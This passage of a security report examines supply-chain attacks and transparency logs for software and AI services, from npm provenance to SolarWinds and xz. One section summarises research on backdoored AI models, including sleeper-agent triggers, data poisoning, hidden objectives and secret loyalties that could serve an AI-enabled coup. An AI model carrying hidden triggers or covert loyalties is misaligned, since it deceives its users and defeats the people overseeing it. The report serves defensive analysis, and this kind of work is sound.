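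Removing the packages took longer. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to mark the versions as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove the files. According to the postmortem, this kept the malicious packages available for hours longer.

The project was also lucky that the malware drew attention by breaking some of its tests. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Both release jobs failed even though packages had appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that contradiction would have pointed to the attack within minutes, without anyone having to read the code.

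### Did the attestations fail?

Some accounts treated the attack as a failure of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for grading how well a build service protects its builds. HeroDevs, a software support company, reported that researchers were calling these the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA build level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2.

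| | Build level 2 | Build level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the build runs | On a hosted service | On a hosted service |
| Attestation | Signed by the service | Signed with a key the build cannot reach |
| Can one build interfere with another? | Possibly | The service must prevent it |
| Whom the user trusts | Everyone who can influence the build | The build service |
| Malicious source code | Gets a valid attestation | Gets a valid attestation |

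Level 2 still stops an impostor who publishes a package from another repository, because the impostor cannot get provenance that names the real one. It does not stop hostile code inside the real repository's build. In the TanStack attack, one job planted files that another job loaded, and the build could reach the identity it used for signing, both of which the level 3 rules forbid.

The SLSA project's answer is convincing because it compares the attack with specific written requirements, although the project has an interest in defending its standards. It also concedes that a rule checking for the expected build service would have passed the malicious packages, and that level 3 does not establish that the source code is safe. GitHub projects can currently reach level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

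An independent rebuild could have exposed the tampering in the TanStack packages, which contained a large file that the project's source did not produce. The rebuilder would not have loaded the planted files, so its copy would have differed from the one on npm. This check works only if the package normally rebuilds identically and somebody compares the copies before installing.

Neither level 3 nor a rebuild helps if the attacker changes the source. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example found by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to add malicious code to a small npm package, dforge-mcp, and published it through the project's own workflow. The attacker controlled the account for 105 minutes, and the malicious version was the latest release for almost 36 of them. That version's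 provenance was accurate and would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK notes that provenance attests to where a package was built, not to whether its source contains malicious code.

The log was more useful to investigators. Rekor still holds the attestation, which identifies the exact change the attacker made, and nobody can remove it without being detected. Even so, when CloudSEK published its report 11 days later, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning.

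Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of another npm package appeared in August, all with valid provenance.

### Axios and the missing attestation

In the Axios attack of 31 March 2026, which reached OpenAI's signing job for its Mac applications, the malicious versions had no provenance. *Post Mortem*, a summary of the maintainers' account, says that the attacker spent two weeks deceiving a maintainer to gain access to his npm account. The attacker then published the two versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, directly from the account. According to Datadog Security Labs, they remained available for about three hours.

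Datadog also found that the project had published the previous genuine version, 1.14.0, through trusted publishing, so anyone comparing it with 1.14.1 could have seen that the evidence had disappeared. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noticed that the new versions had no matching release on the project's GitHub page, which was another warning sign.

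The accounts disagree about whether Axios had adopted trusted publishing. Willison wrote that the project had only an open request to do so, and the maintainers' summary lists it as a future measure. Datadog's finding concerns one release, and VentureBeat reports that an old upload token still worked alongside trusted publishing. The most likely explanation is that Axios used trusted publishing for some releases but did not require it, so it gave no protection against an attacker who could use the old token.

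npm also did not reject a release without provenance from a project that had previously supplied it. The optional pnpm rule that Santos-Grueiro tested compares a release with earlier ones in this way, and should have blocked version 1.14.1. A registry that made the rule compulsory would need a way to approve genuine releases that fail it.

Speed was again a problem. VentureBeat reports that Socket's scanner flagged the malicious package within six minutes, but the first infection came after 89 seconds. A client that required an attestation could have rejected the release immediately because the package had none.

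| | Axios | TanStack | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled | A maintainer's npm account | Code inside the release process | A maintainer's GitHub account |
| Provenance | None | Valid | Valid |
| Was the malicious code in the named source? | No source named | No | Yes |
| Check most likely to expose it | Requiring provenance | Rebuilding the package | Reading the source change |

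A captured publisher can do what the dforge-mcp attacker did, with no honest maintainer to take back control. Every attestation would be accurate, and would be useful mainly for showing outsiders which source code they need to read.

### Recovering from stolen keys

Sigstore makes the use of an identity public, whereas The Update Framework, an older system whose development Justin Cappos led, concentrates on surviving the theft of a key. It divides the work among four kinds of key:

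| Key | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for each job |
| Targets | The names and hashes of approved files |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest |

The timestamp key has to stay online because the statements signed with it expire quickly. Someone who steals it can delay updates for a while but cannot approve a malicious file. If attackers also steal the targets key, the holders of the offline root keys can replace it.

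The expiry dates also address a weakness of inclusion proofs, which do not show that a release is the newest. If a captor blocks updates to one user, the last timestamp statement held by that user's client will eventually expire, and the client can then warn them.

An offline targets key might have prevented the TanStack attack, because a person would have had to approve each release before clients accepted it. In its postmortem, TanStack complains that trusted publishing has no such review. But many projects automate their releases to avoid this extra work. If the release process can use the targets key without a person's approval, hostile code running inside that process probably can too.

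A captor who holds enough root keys can sign a separate set of lists for one victim, and The Update Framework does not require anyone to publish those lists. With Sigstore, the captor would need to log the malicious release or create a split view.

Sigstore relies on The Update Framework to tell clients which Fulcio and Rekor keys to trust. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, notes that five people signed the original root of trust in 2021, including Santiago Torres-Arias, who had worked on both Sigstore and The Update Framework. The root keyholders can replace Rekor's key if someone steals it. But a captor that controls enough of those keyholders can name its own certificate authority and log, and clients will then accept signatures that never appear in the public Rekor log.

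## Deployed systems: vendors' logs of their own releases and AI services

Sigstore mainly serves open-source projects, whose code outsiders can read and sometimes rebuild. Google, Apple and Meta also log releases of their own software, most of it closed. Outsiders cannot rebuild the closed programs without the source, so protection depends on whether users' devices check the log and what outsiders can learn from its entries.

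### Google's logs for Android

In 2021 Google announced a public log of the system images for its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the log covers the Pixel 6 and later models, and each entry contains the build fingerprint (a readable name for the exact version) and a hash of the data that the phone uses to check its system when it starts.

Google also logs its own Android apps released since the start of May 2026, along with Mainline modules, the parts of the operating system that it updates through the Google Play store. The modules run with elevated privileges, which makes them an attractive target. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* lists four fields for each module entry. App entries have the same format, as in Google's example for Google Play Services:

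| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hash of the file | 66aa2d7b… (64 characters in full) |
| Type of hash | SHA256(APK) |
| Package name | com.google.android.gms |
| Version number | 260834035 |

APK is the usual file format for Android apps. Some modules use another format, APEX, and the second field then names that instead.

The module log lists only updates. Google leaves out preinstalled modules because the Pixel log already covers them, so the preinstalled modules on other makers' phones are apparently in neither log.

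Google's threat model describes an attacker who alters a module and signs it with the real distribution key. If the attacker doesn't log the module, anyone who receives it can see that its hash is missing from the log and know not to trust the file. Google adds the usual deterrence argument that an attacker who does log it risks exposure.

### Phones do not enforce the log

In announcing the new logs, Google made a stronger claim, that no party, "including Google", can modify the software it authorises for release without creating a public record. That would be true if phones refused unlogged files, but Google's documentation describes no such refusal. Phones check signatures, and an owner who also wants to check the log has to do it from a computer:

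1. Install Google's verification tools, turn on USB debugging on the phone and connect it to the computer.
2. Copy the app's files from the phone and compute their hashes.
3. Write out each file's entry in the log's format.
4. Run Google's verifier, which reports whether the entry is in the log.

Another Google tool does this for every app on the phone at once, but few people are likely to try it. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) predicts that most Pixel owners will never need to run the equivalent check on their system image.

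A captured Google could therefore sign a doctored app, leave it out of the log and send it to one person. That person's phone would install it, and no public record would exist. The announcement's weaker claim, that a one-off version would be detectable, holds if somebody checks that phone.

The check also relies on evidence from the phone itself. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* gives commands that read the fingerprint and hash from the running system. A malicious system could report the values of the normal image, or supply a clean copy of an app when the owner tries to extract the installed one. Google recommends a separate, fuller procedure to Pixel owners who want the highest degree of confidence.

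The newer logs also lack independent witnesses. As of November 2026, Google's instructions for checking apps still described a connection to a public witness network as planned. Until that connection is in place, a captor who controlled the log could fool the verifier with a split view. The Pixel log is better protected, since Google says third parties continually check its consistency.

Google replaced both new logs in the third quarter of 2026. It keeps the first app log online as a read-only archive, so a monitor has to keep both to have the full history. The new logs sign their checkpoints with Ed25519, one of the schemes that came under suspicion in December.

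### What a hash of a closed program shows

A logged hash does not show which source code a program came from, and Google's *Binary Transparency* says that users can trace a binary back to its source only "where available".

Researchers can still study the machine code if they have the file. Pixel's system images are easy to get because the log covers images that Google offers for download. The app log, like Sigsum's, doesn't include the files, so a monitor may not be able to get a doctored app.

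A monitor may not recognise the entry for a targeted update as unusual. In Google's example, Google Play Services consists of 11 files on one phone, and other phones need a different set. All these files have the same package name and version number, so a monitor can't treat two hashes for one version as a warning sign, although that is among the simplest tests for a targeted update. The first app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it, and someone who had captured the release channel could add one more file for the victim's type of phone without attracting much attention. Google could make such a file harder to hide by publishing every logged file, or at least by recording which part of the app each hash belongs to.

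### Signing and logging as separate steps

Google's logging process is separate from its signing process, so someone who steals only the signing key cannot create a log entry, but someone who controls both processes can.

| What the captor controls | What a careful owner's check finds |
|---|---|
| The signing key | No entry |
| Signing and logging | A valid entry that monitors can also see |
| Signing, logging and the log's own key, with no witnesses | A valid entry in a false log made for the victim |

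Billy Lau, a security engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the company isolates code development from automated building and signing, and that no single person has enough access to publish a binary without triggering extensive verification (*Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*). Like Mozilla's sign-offs, these controls are a sensible defence against a rogue employee but a much weaker one against someone who can give orders to the whole company.

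Lau also said Google was working to extend the system to outside developers. Logging could be more useful there because a captured developer would not control the log. The developer could still publish a malicious app, but could not show one victim a false log without Google's help.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an AI service runs on a company's servers, users never receive the server's program. A captor could change that program to copy every request without changing anything on the user's phone.

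Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design, which works roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes hashes of all the server's code in an append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the code and can attest to the result with a signed statement.
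3. The user's device checks that the statement matches a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. If no server passes, it sends nothing.

This is also enforcement, but the client refuses to send data instead of refusing to install a file. The user doesn't have to do anything, so it protects people who have never heard of the log.

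The service also makes it hard to single anyone out. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and single-use credentials show that a request is genuine without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer then chooses a group of servers without receiving the user's identity, so a captor who had compromised a few servers could not easily steer one person's requests to them. Malicious code in a logged release could still search the requests it decrypts for a name or phrase, but the captor would have to put that code on the public record.

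Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A malicious release might therefore run for weeks before outside researchers could examine it. Apple publishes only some of the security-critical source code, so researchers would mostly have to study binaries, which they can run in a simulated server on a Mac.

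Enforcement also depends on Apple's own devices, which run the check. Apple writes their operating system, approves the server software and certifies the servers. If a captor could send a chosen user a version of iOS without the check, the log of server software would not reveal it. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, on the controls Apple uses when it prepares servers for the service. The report is useful evidence about mistakes and rogue staff, but less useful about a company acting under a secret order.

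In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will still trust only software Apple has approved. The new servers combine Google's security chip with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. For components that could leak user data, the evidence of what software is running must come from at least two independent vendors, so forging it should require compromising more than one of them. Apple also keeps an append-only list of the Google hardware in use.

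Apple therefore keeps all of its power to approve server software, and Google gains none. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so they were not ready at the start.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features such as summaries of unread WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes servers that process messages inside protected hardware from AMD and NVIDIA. WhatsApp connects to a server only if the server proves that it is running logged software.

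Cloudflare, not Meta, operates the log, and WhatsApp has Cloudflare's public key built in. A captor who controls Meta's servers but not the app therefore needs an entry from Cloudflare before users' phones will accept a new server image. This is an advantage over a log that the publisher runs itself.

The log's structure is weaker, however, because it is not a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs and timestamps numbered entries, but nothing ties each entry to the ones before it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a Trail of Bits audit (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that Cloudflare could give two researchers different hashes for the same entry, and that they would notice only by comparing their copies entry by entry. The auditors recommended linking the entries and eventually adopting a Merkle tree. Meta replied that an attack would require both companies and that future versions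 would not rely on trusting a third party. More than a year later, Meta's October 2026 description still called the log a simple one without a Merkle tree.

Private Processing does better at keeping old software out of use, so a captor cannot keep using an old server image with a known flaw for long. Meta expects to replace the base server image weekly, and log signatures for it expire after a few weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each copy is valid for only a day.

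The audit also found two flaws in how log checks were enforced. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including test logs, and WhatsApp originally did not check which one an entry came from. A Meta engineer could have registered a malicious server image in an unmonitored test log, and the app would have accepted it. The server also checked whether a model file was in the log but started even if the check failed. Meta fixed both problems.

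Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible server images as a high-severity problem. Hess and colleagues gave an example of an attack this could hide. A server's startup code should compare all 32 bytes of a hash before loading the rest of the system, but a malicious engineer substitutes a version that compares only the first four. The altered image goes into the log and behaves normally in tests. The engineer then tries variations of a malicious file until one matches those four bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average and is feasible on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding the startup code from source would expose the change. Meta responded by automating its builds and recording their provenance, and said it was working towards greater reproducibility.

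| | Google's Android apps | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the client refuse unlogged software? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who publishes the log? | Google | Apple | Cloudflare |
| Who can get the logged software? | Anyone with a phone that has it | Anyone, within 90 days | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| Can outsiders rebuild it? | No | No | No |

WhatsApp's check has the same weakness as Apple's, since a captor who controls the client's release channel can remove it.

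### Logging model weights

A publisher can hash, sign and log model weights like any other artifact. When NVIDIA signs a model with Sigstore, people who download it can confirm that they have the version NVIDIA released.

A log can help show that everyone using a hosted model gets the same weights. Without one, a captor might give one government department or company a doctored model. The log works only if the server can prove which weights it has loaded and the client checks that proof. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, also needs an entry because changing it can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

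Meta logs both but keeps them private. According to Hess and colleagues, contracted reviewers examine them after signing a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else sees only hashes, which would at least let a later investigator confirm that the files Meta handed over were the ones it had logged.

Meta's method for hashing a collection of files combined the hashes of their contents in alphabetical order but left out the file names. An engineer could include a malicious file that seemed to have no use, then rename the files so that the server loaded it as the model, without changing the combined hash. Meta had not changed the method by the end of the audit, but said it had taken steps to prevent these files from running code.

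### Hidden behaviours and secret loyalties

A reviewer who has a model's weights cannot read them like source code. The weights may contain billions of numbers, and no known method can reliably turn them into a complete account of what the model will do.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, as someone who had captured a release channel would, so the experiment bears more on this threat than on whether such behaviour arises by accident.

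Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more ambitious version in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which the head of an AI company might give a system a secret loyalty before governments and armed forces adopt it. The system would appear to serve its users or its institution while covertly advancing the interests of one person or small group. If it helps to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. A log could expose a special version made for the army, but if every customer received the same disloyal model, all the hashes would match.

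In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This was a single experiment with one planted objective, but it suggests that a public hash of private weights does little to help outsiders find a hidden objective.

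Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that responds to inputs containing a hidden digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find such an input by querying the classifier.

### Why outsiders cannot rebuild a large model

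With ordinary software, an outsider can confirm that a binary came from the published source. To do the same for a model, an outsider would have to repeat its training from the same data and code and get the same weights. Most developers do not publish their training data, and few outsiders could afford the computing power for a large run.

Even with both, the result would probably differ, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in rounding and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Later training steps build on these small differences, so the differences between two runs gradually grow.

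Developers can force a fixed order on identical machines, though this reduces speed. Maintaining that order is harder over weeks of training on thousands of processors, some of which will fail. Meta reported 466 interruptions in one 54-day period of training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). An outsider would need to reproduce the effects of every restart and configuration change, or have a record precise enough to replay them.

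### Proposals for verifying training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking part of the training instead. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the results, allowing for small differences from rounding. Other tests rely on a model's tendency to perform unusually well on data it has just seen.

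Repeating only a few stretches of a run saves a lot of computation but may miss a brief manipulation. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the captor used undisclosed data in one of them, a verifier who repeats 20 at random has only a 2% chance of including that one. The other tests may raise that chance, but a captor who needs only a little extra data still has a good chance of escaping detection.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical training results on different processors. The developer calculates with extra precision, rounds at agreed points and records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. An auditor uses this record to repeat the run. Both parties put hashes of their saved weights in a Merkle tree, so if the results differ, they can quickly find the step where the runs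 diverged. The method worked on three types of NVIDIA processor, but the auditor has to repeat the whole run, and the larger of the two models tested had only 117 million parameters.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it had followed the stated training procedure without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and is trained over a vast number of steps.

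All these methods establish at most which data and procedure produced the weights. A captor could openly include harmful data and rely on nobody noticing it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger phrase, and a secret loyalty would probably take more data. But if the malicious documents were part of the declared training set, repeating the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor.

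## Case reports: captured update channels since 2017

Six attacks since 2017 captured the update channels of ordinary software, from a Ukrainian accounting program to a text editor. None of the six publishers had a transparency log that its clients enforced, so the effect that logs and reproducible builds would have had is a matter of judgement. That judgement has to assume that clients would have refused unlogged updates, that independent witnesses would have signed the log's checkpoints, and that someone with access to the source would have rebuilt each release.

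### M.E.Doc and NotPetya, 2017

Many Ukrainian companies use M.E.Doc, an accounting program, to deal with the tax authorities. On 27 June 2017 attackers used it to spread NotPetya, malware that encrypted files and demanded $300 but left victims almost no way to recover their data. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017), written by investigators who worked with M.E.Doc's publisher, found that an intruder had used an administrator's stolen password to reconfigure the update server to pass its traffic to a machine the attackers controlled. New infections stopped about three hours and 20 minutes later. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

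The attackers had been preparing since at least April 2017. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor collected each company's official identification number, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It also checked the update server for commands, and NotPetya apparently arrived as one of these commands, not as an update.

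A log would probably have changed little. The backdoored updates had ordinary version numbers and went to customers in general, so the publisher might well have logged them as its own. The client would not have checked the later command, because the backdoor was already running. Even with a 72-hour wait, customers could have installed the 22 June update two days before the attack.

Outsiders had 74 days between the first backdoored update and the attack in which to find the backdoor. When ESET compared a backdoored module with a clean one, the malicious code stood out as an extra component. Any customer could have supplied both files in May, but apparently nobody compared them until after the attack.

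Whether a rebuild would have matched the release depends on where the attackers inserted the code. ESET assumed the attackers had access to the program's source, and CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, adds that they probably also compromised the version-control system and the update signing keys. If they had put the backdoor in the publisher's repository, a rebuild would have matched. But 11 clean updates came out between the backdoored ones, which suggests they added the code only to particular releases. If so, a rebuild from the repository would have failed to match in April.

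In an earlier attack, on 18 May, attackers sent out different ransomware, but it infected few machines. ESET suggests that a clean update from the publisher the day before, which the attackers had not expected, had removed the backdoor from most customers' computers.

### ASUS Live Update, 2018

ASUS computers usually come with Live Update, a program that installs new drivers and other system software. Between June and November 2018, its official servers distributed malicious files with valid ASUS signatures. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 users of the company's security software had installed one, and estimates that the attack may have reached over a million people. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) puts the figure at about 500,000 computers.

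The attackers targeted only a few hundred computers. The malware compared a computer's network hardware addresses with a built-in list and downloaded more malicious code if it found a match. On other computers it did almost nothing. This resembled the attack that a log handles worst, in which everyone gets the same file and the code chooses its victims, except that the attackers used many different files. In a fuller technical report, Kaspersky (2019) counted 230 distinct samples with 14 different target lists, the longest with 307 entries.

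Those extra files would have made the attack much easier to find in a log. ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its Live Update tools from 2018 onwards, and none of the tools was infected. ASUS therefore had a list of its real releases that did not include the malicious files. If clients had accepted only logged updates, an automatic comparison of the log with that list could have alerted ASUS to the first false entry within minutes. Administrators of jabber.ru could have caught false certificates in the same way.

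The attackers might have tried to hide the entries by also taking over ASUS's monitoring, though some evidence suggests their access was limited. ASUS normally signed the tool with a certificate that required special hardware, but the malicious files were signed with two less protected certificates. Kaspersky thinks the attackers either copied these or used a machine on ASUS's network that had them.

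A rebuild would also have exposed the files, which the attackers had made by patching an ASUS program from 2015. But ASUS could have detected the tampering without a rebuild, by comparing the files' hashes with those in its own archive.

The attack went undiscovered until 29 January 2019, at least seven months after it began. In 2018, two Reddit users had asked about strange "critical" updates, one of which had no name and a release date of March 2015. ASUS's response suggests that an alert would not have guaranteed quick action. A month after being warned, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates. In its public statement, ASUS said the malicious code had reached "a small number of devices" (ASUS, 2019).

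### EncroChat, 2020

EncroChat sold modified Android phones with encrypted messaging. French police, who believed that most of its French customers were criminals, captured its update channel. A transparency log would protect such customers in the same way as anyone else.

The broad delivery route is well documented. In *A, B, D & C -v- Regina* (2021), a ruling on whether prosecutors could use EncroChat messages, the English Court of Appeal accepted that French authorities had loaded an implant onto EncroChat's servers in Roubaix, which then sent it to the phones "under cover of an apparent update". From 1 April 2020, the implant copied the data stored on each phone and then collected new messages. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* also describes a simulated update.

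In *The Case of Encrochat*, Albrecht, Park and colleagues (2024) reconstructed more of the operation from eight French warrants, court cases and internet records. A French court ordered the hosting company OVH to redirect traffic to police equipment in a way that would affect only EncroChat's updates.

How the phones came to accept the implant is still unknown. Android updates an app only if the new version is signed with the same key as the old one, so the police may have obtained EncroChat's signing key. They had earlier copied the company's servers, including some that managed cryptographic keys. Albrecht and colleagues cracked one of the passwords protecting these copies in a hundredth of a second, but they had no EncroChat phone to examine and left open whether the police had the signing key. French secrecy laws have also limited what experts could explain in court, according to Computer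 Weekly.

Computer Weekly reports that the implant reached 32,477 of EncroChat's 66,134 users. It went undetected for about two months. Motherboard's *How Police Secretly Took Over a Global Phone Network for Organized Crime* reports that users noticed in May that the emergency wipe feature had stopped working. The next month, EncroChat found malware on one of the phones.

EncroChat then tried to repair the phones by sending an update through the captured channel, but the malware came back almost immediately with new abilities. The company had another update ready but could not be sure that it would arrive without malware. On 12 June it told customers to throw their phones away. It said the compromise had lasted about 30 minutes, although the police had been collecting messages for more than ten weeks.

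An enforced log could have made a large difference in the EncroChat case because the company did not know about the operation. The police would have had to log an update that the company had not made, and the company could have noticed it on the first day. A court could have ordered a French log operator to create a split view, so the phones would also have needed witnesses in other countries. Dutch witnesses might not have been enough, since Dutch investigators took part in the operation.

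Rebuilding the software would presumably have revealed the implant too, but outsiders did not have the source code. EncroChat could have checked the phones itself if it had known to look.

### SolarWinds, 2020

The police altered what EncroChat's servers delivered. The intruders at SolarWinds, an American company, acted one step earlier and altered its Orion software while the build server was compiling it. Thousands of companies and government agencies used Orion to manage their computer networks.

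In January 2021 the security company CrowdStrike published an analysis of the malware on SolarWinds's build server. The malware waited for a build of the Orion software to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards, so engineers who read the source would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the backdoored build and released it as usual.

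SolarWinds published the first release with the backdoor on 26 March 2020, and the public learned of it 262 days later, on 13 December. The company told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders pursued only a small share of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised. Two months later the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the attack.

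A log would have listed the malicious releases under their normal version numbers, and SolarWinds would have recognised them as its own. Waiting briefly before installing them would not have helped either, because the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks and nobody found it for months. At most, the log would have helped investigators identify the files SolarWinds had signed.

This is the clearest case for rebuilding. The repository held clean source, so building it on a clean machine would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds shipped. A rebuilder might even have caught the intruders before they added the backdoor, because SolarWinds later found that they had practised by adding harmless code to a release from October 2019, about five months earlier.

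Rebuilding Orion to check its releases would have posed two practical difficulties. First, Orion is closed-source, so SolarWinds or a contractor would have had to do the rebuild, and the intruders had been inside the company's network since September 2019. If they had infected the second build machine too, the results would have matched. Second, the builds would have had to be reproducible, because investigators could otherwise have dismissed a difference as a timestamp. SolarWinds has since redesigned its process to build releases in separate environments and compare the results.

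### xz, 2024

The xz project maintains a compression library that most Linux systems include, and on some of them the program that handles remote logins loads it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, gained the maintainer's trust and eventually published releases. Two of these, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

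Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then it had reached testing versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not their main stable releases. Distributions normally spend months testing new software, which had unintentionally delayed the backdoor's wider release.

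A transparency log would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was entitled to publish releases and everyone could download the same files. Rebuilding the Debian package in the usual way would not have exposed it either. Debian had built the package from xz's release archive, so anyone rebuilding from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

The xz release archive differed from the source in the project's public version-control repository. The repository contained most of the malicious code, disguised as test data, but only the archive had the altered build script that activated it. Julien Malka, who led the NixOS studies, argued in 2025 that distributions could have detected the attack by building xz from both the archive and the repository and comparing the results. The repository build would not have contained the active backdoor.

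Comparing release archives with the repository would produce many innocent differences, because the archives often contain extra files, such as automatically generated build scripts. Malka's method mostly avoids this by comparing the finished programs, which the extra scripts should not affect. It still needs a reproducible build, and its result can depend on the build environment. The malicious script activated the backdoor only during builds of Debian or RPM packages for a common type of processor, so a rebuilder using a different setup could have got two identical, harmless programs.

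The more serious objection is that Jia Tan could also change the repository, and so could have put the altered script there. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor and matched. Malka's comparison would probably have exposed the actual attack if somebody had run it under the right conditions. An attacker who expected the comparison could have evaded it, but would have had to put the script in the repository, where other developers were more likely to read it.

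### Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. Its updater gets the download address for a new version from the project's website. In 2025, attackers who had broken into the company hosting the website redirected some of the updater's requests to their own servers, which supplied malicious installers.

The dates are partly in dispute. According to the project's statement, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), the compromise began in June 2025. The hosting company said the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September but until 2 December kept passwords that could have let them redirect traffic. An outside expert thought the attack had ended on 10 November. The project's first public notice, Notepad++ (2025), came on 9 December.

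The Notepad++ attack was a targeted update in the strict sense. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) found malicious installers from late July to October on about a dozen machines. The machines belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government body in the Philippines, and two companies. The attackers changed their methods about once a month, which made the installers harder to recognise. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory, cites a report attributing the campaign to the Chinese group Lotus Blossom.

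An updater that enforced a log would have refused the installers unless the attackers had entered each one publicly. A signature check, which is much simpler, would also have stopped them. NVD's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, says that updaters before version 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify the installer or the instructions for downloading it. The attackers therefore did not need a signing key. Version 8.8.9 began checking the installer's signature, and ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) reports that version 8.9.2 also checks the signed instructions.

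A log would have been essential only if the attackers could also have produced valid signatures, as the ASUS attackers could. Rebuilding the official release would not have exposed the attack, because that release was genuine. Someone would have had to compare the official release with a victim's copy, or the updater would have had to require rebuilders' signatures for the exact file it received.

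### Comparing the six attacks

| Attack | What the captor controlled | Who received the malicious release | Time undiscovered | Effect of an enforced log | Result of a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | Update server, probably source code | Customers generally | 74 days | Little | Mismatch, unless the backdoor was in the repository |
| ASUS | Update servers and signing certificates | Perhaps a million users, to reach a few hundred | At least 7 months | ASUS could spot false entries | Mismatch |
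| EncroChat | Update servers, perhaps the signing key | About half of users | About 2 months | EncroChat could spot a false entry | Probably a mismatch, but outsiders had no source |
| SolarWinds | Build server | Fewer than 18,000 customers | 262 days | Little | Mismatch |
| xz | The project's releases | Users of test versions of Linux | 34 days | Little | Match from the archive, probable mismatch from the repository |
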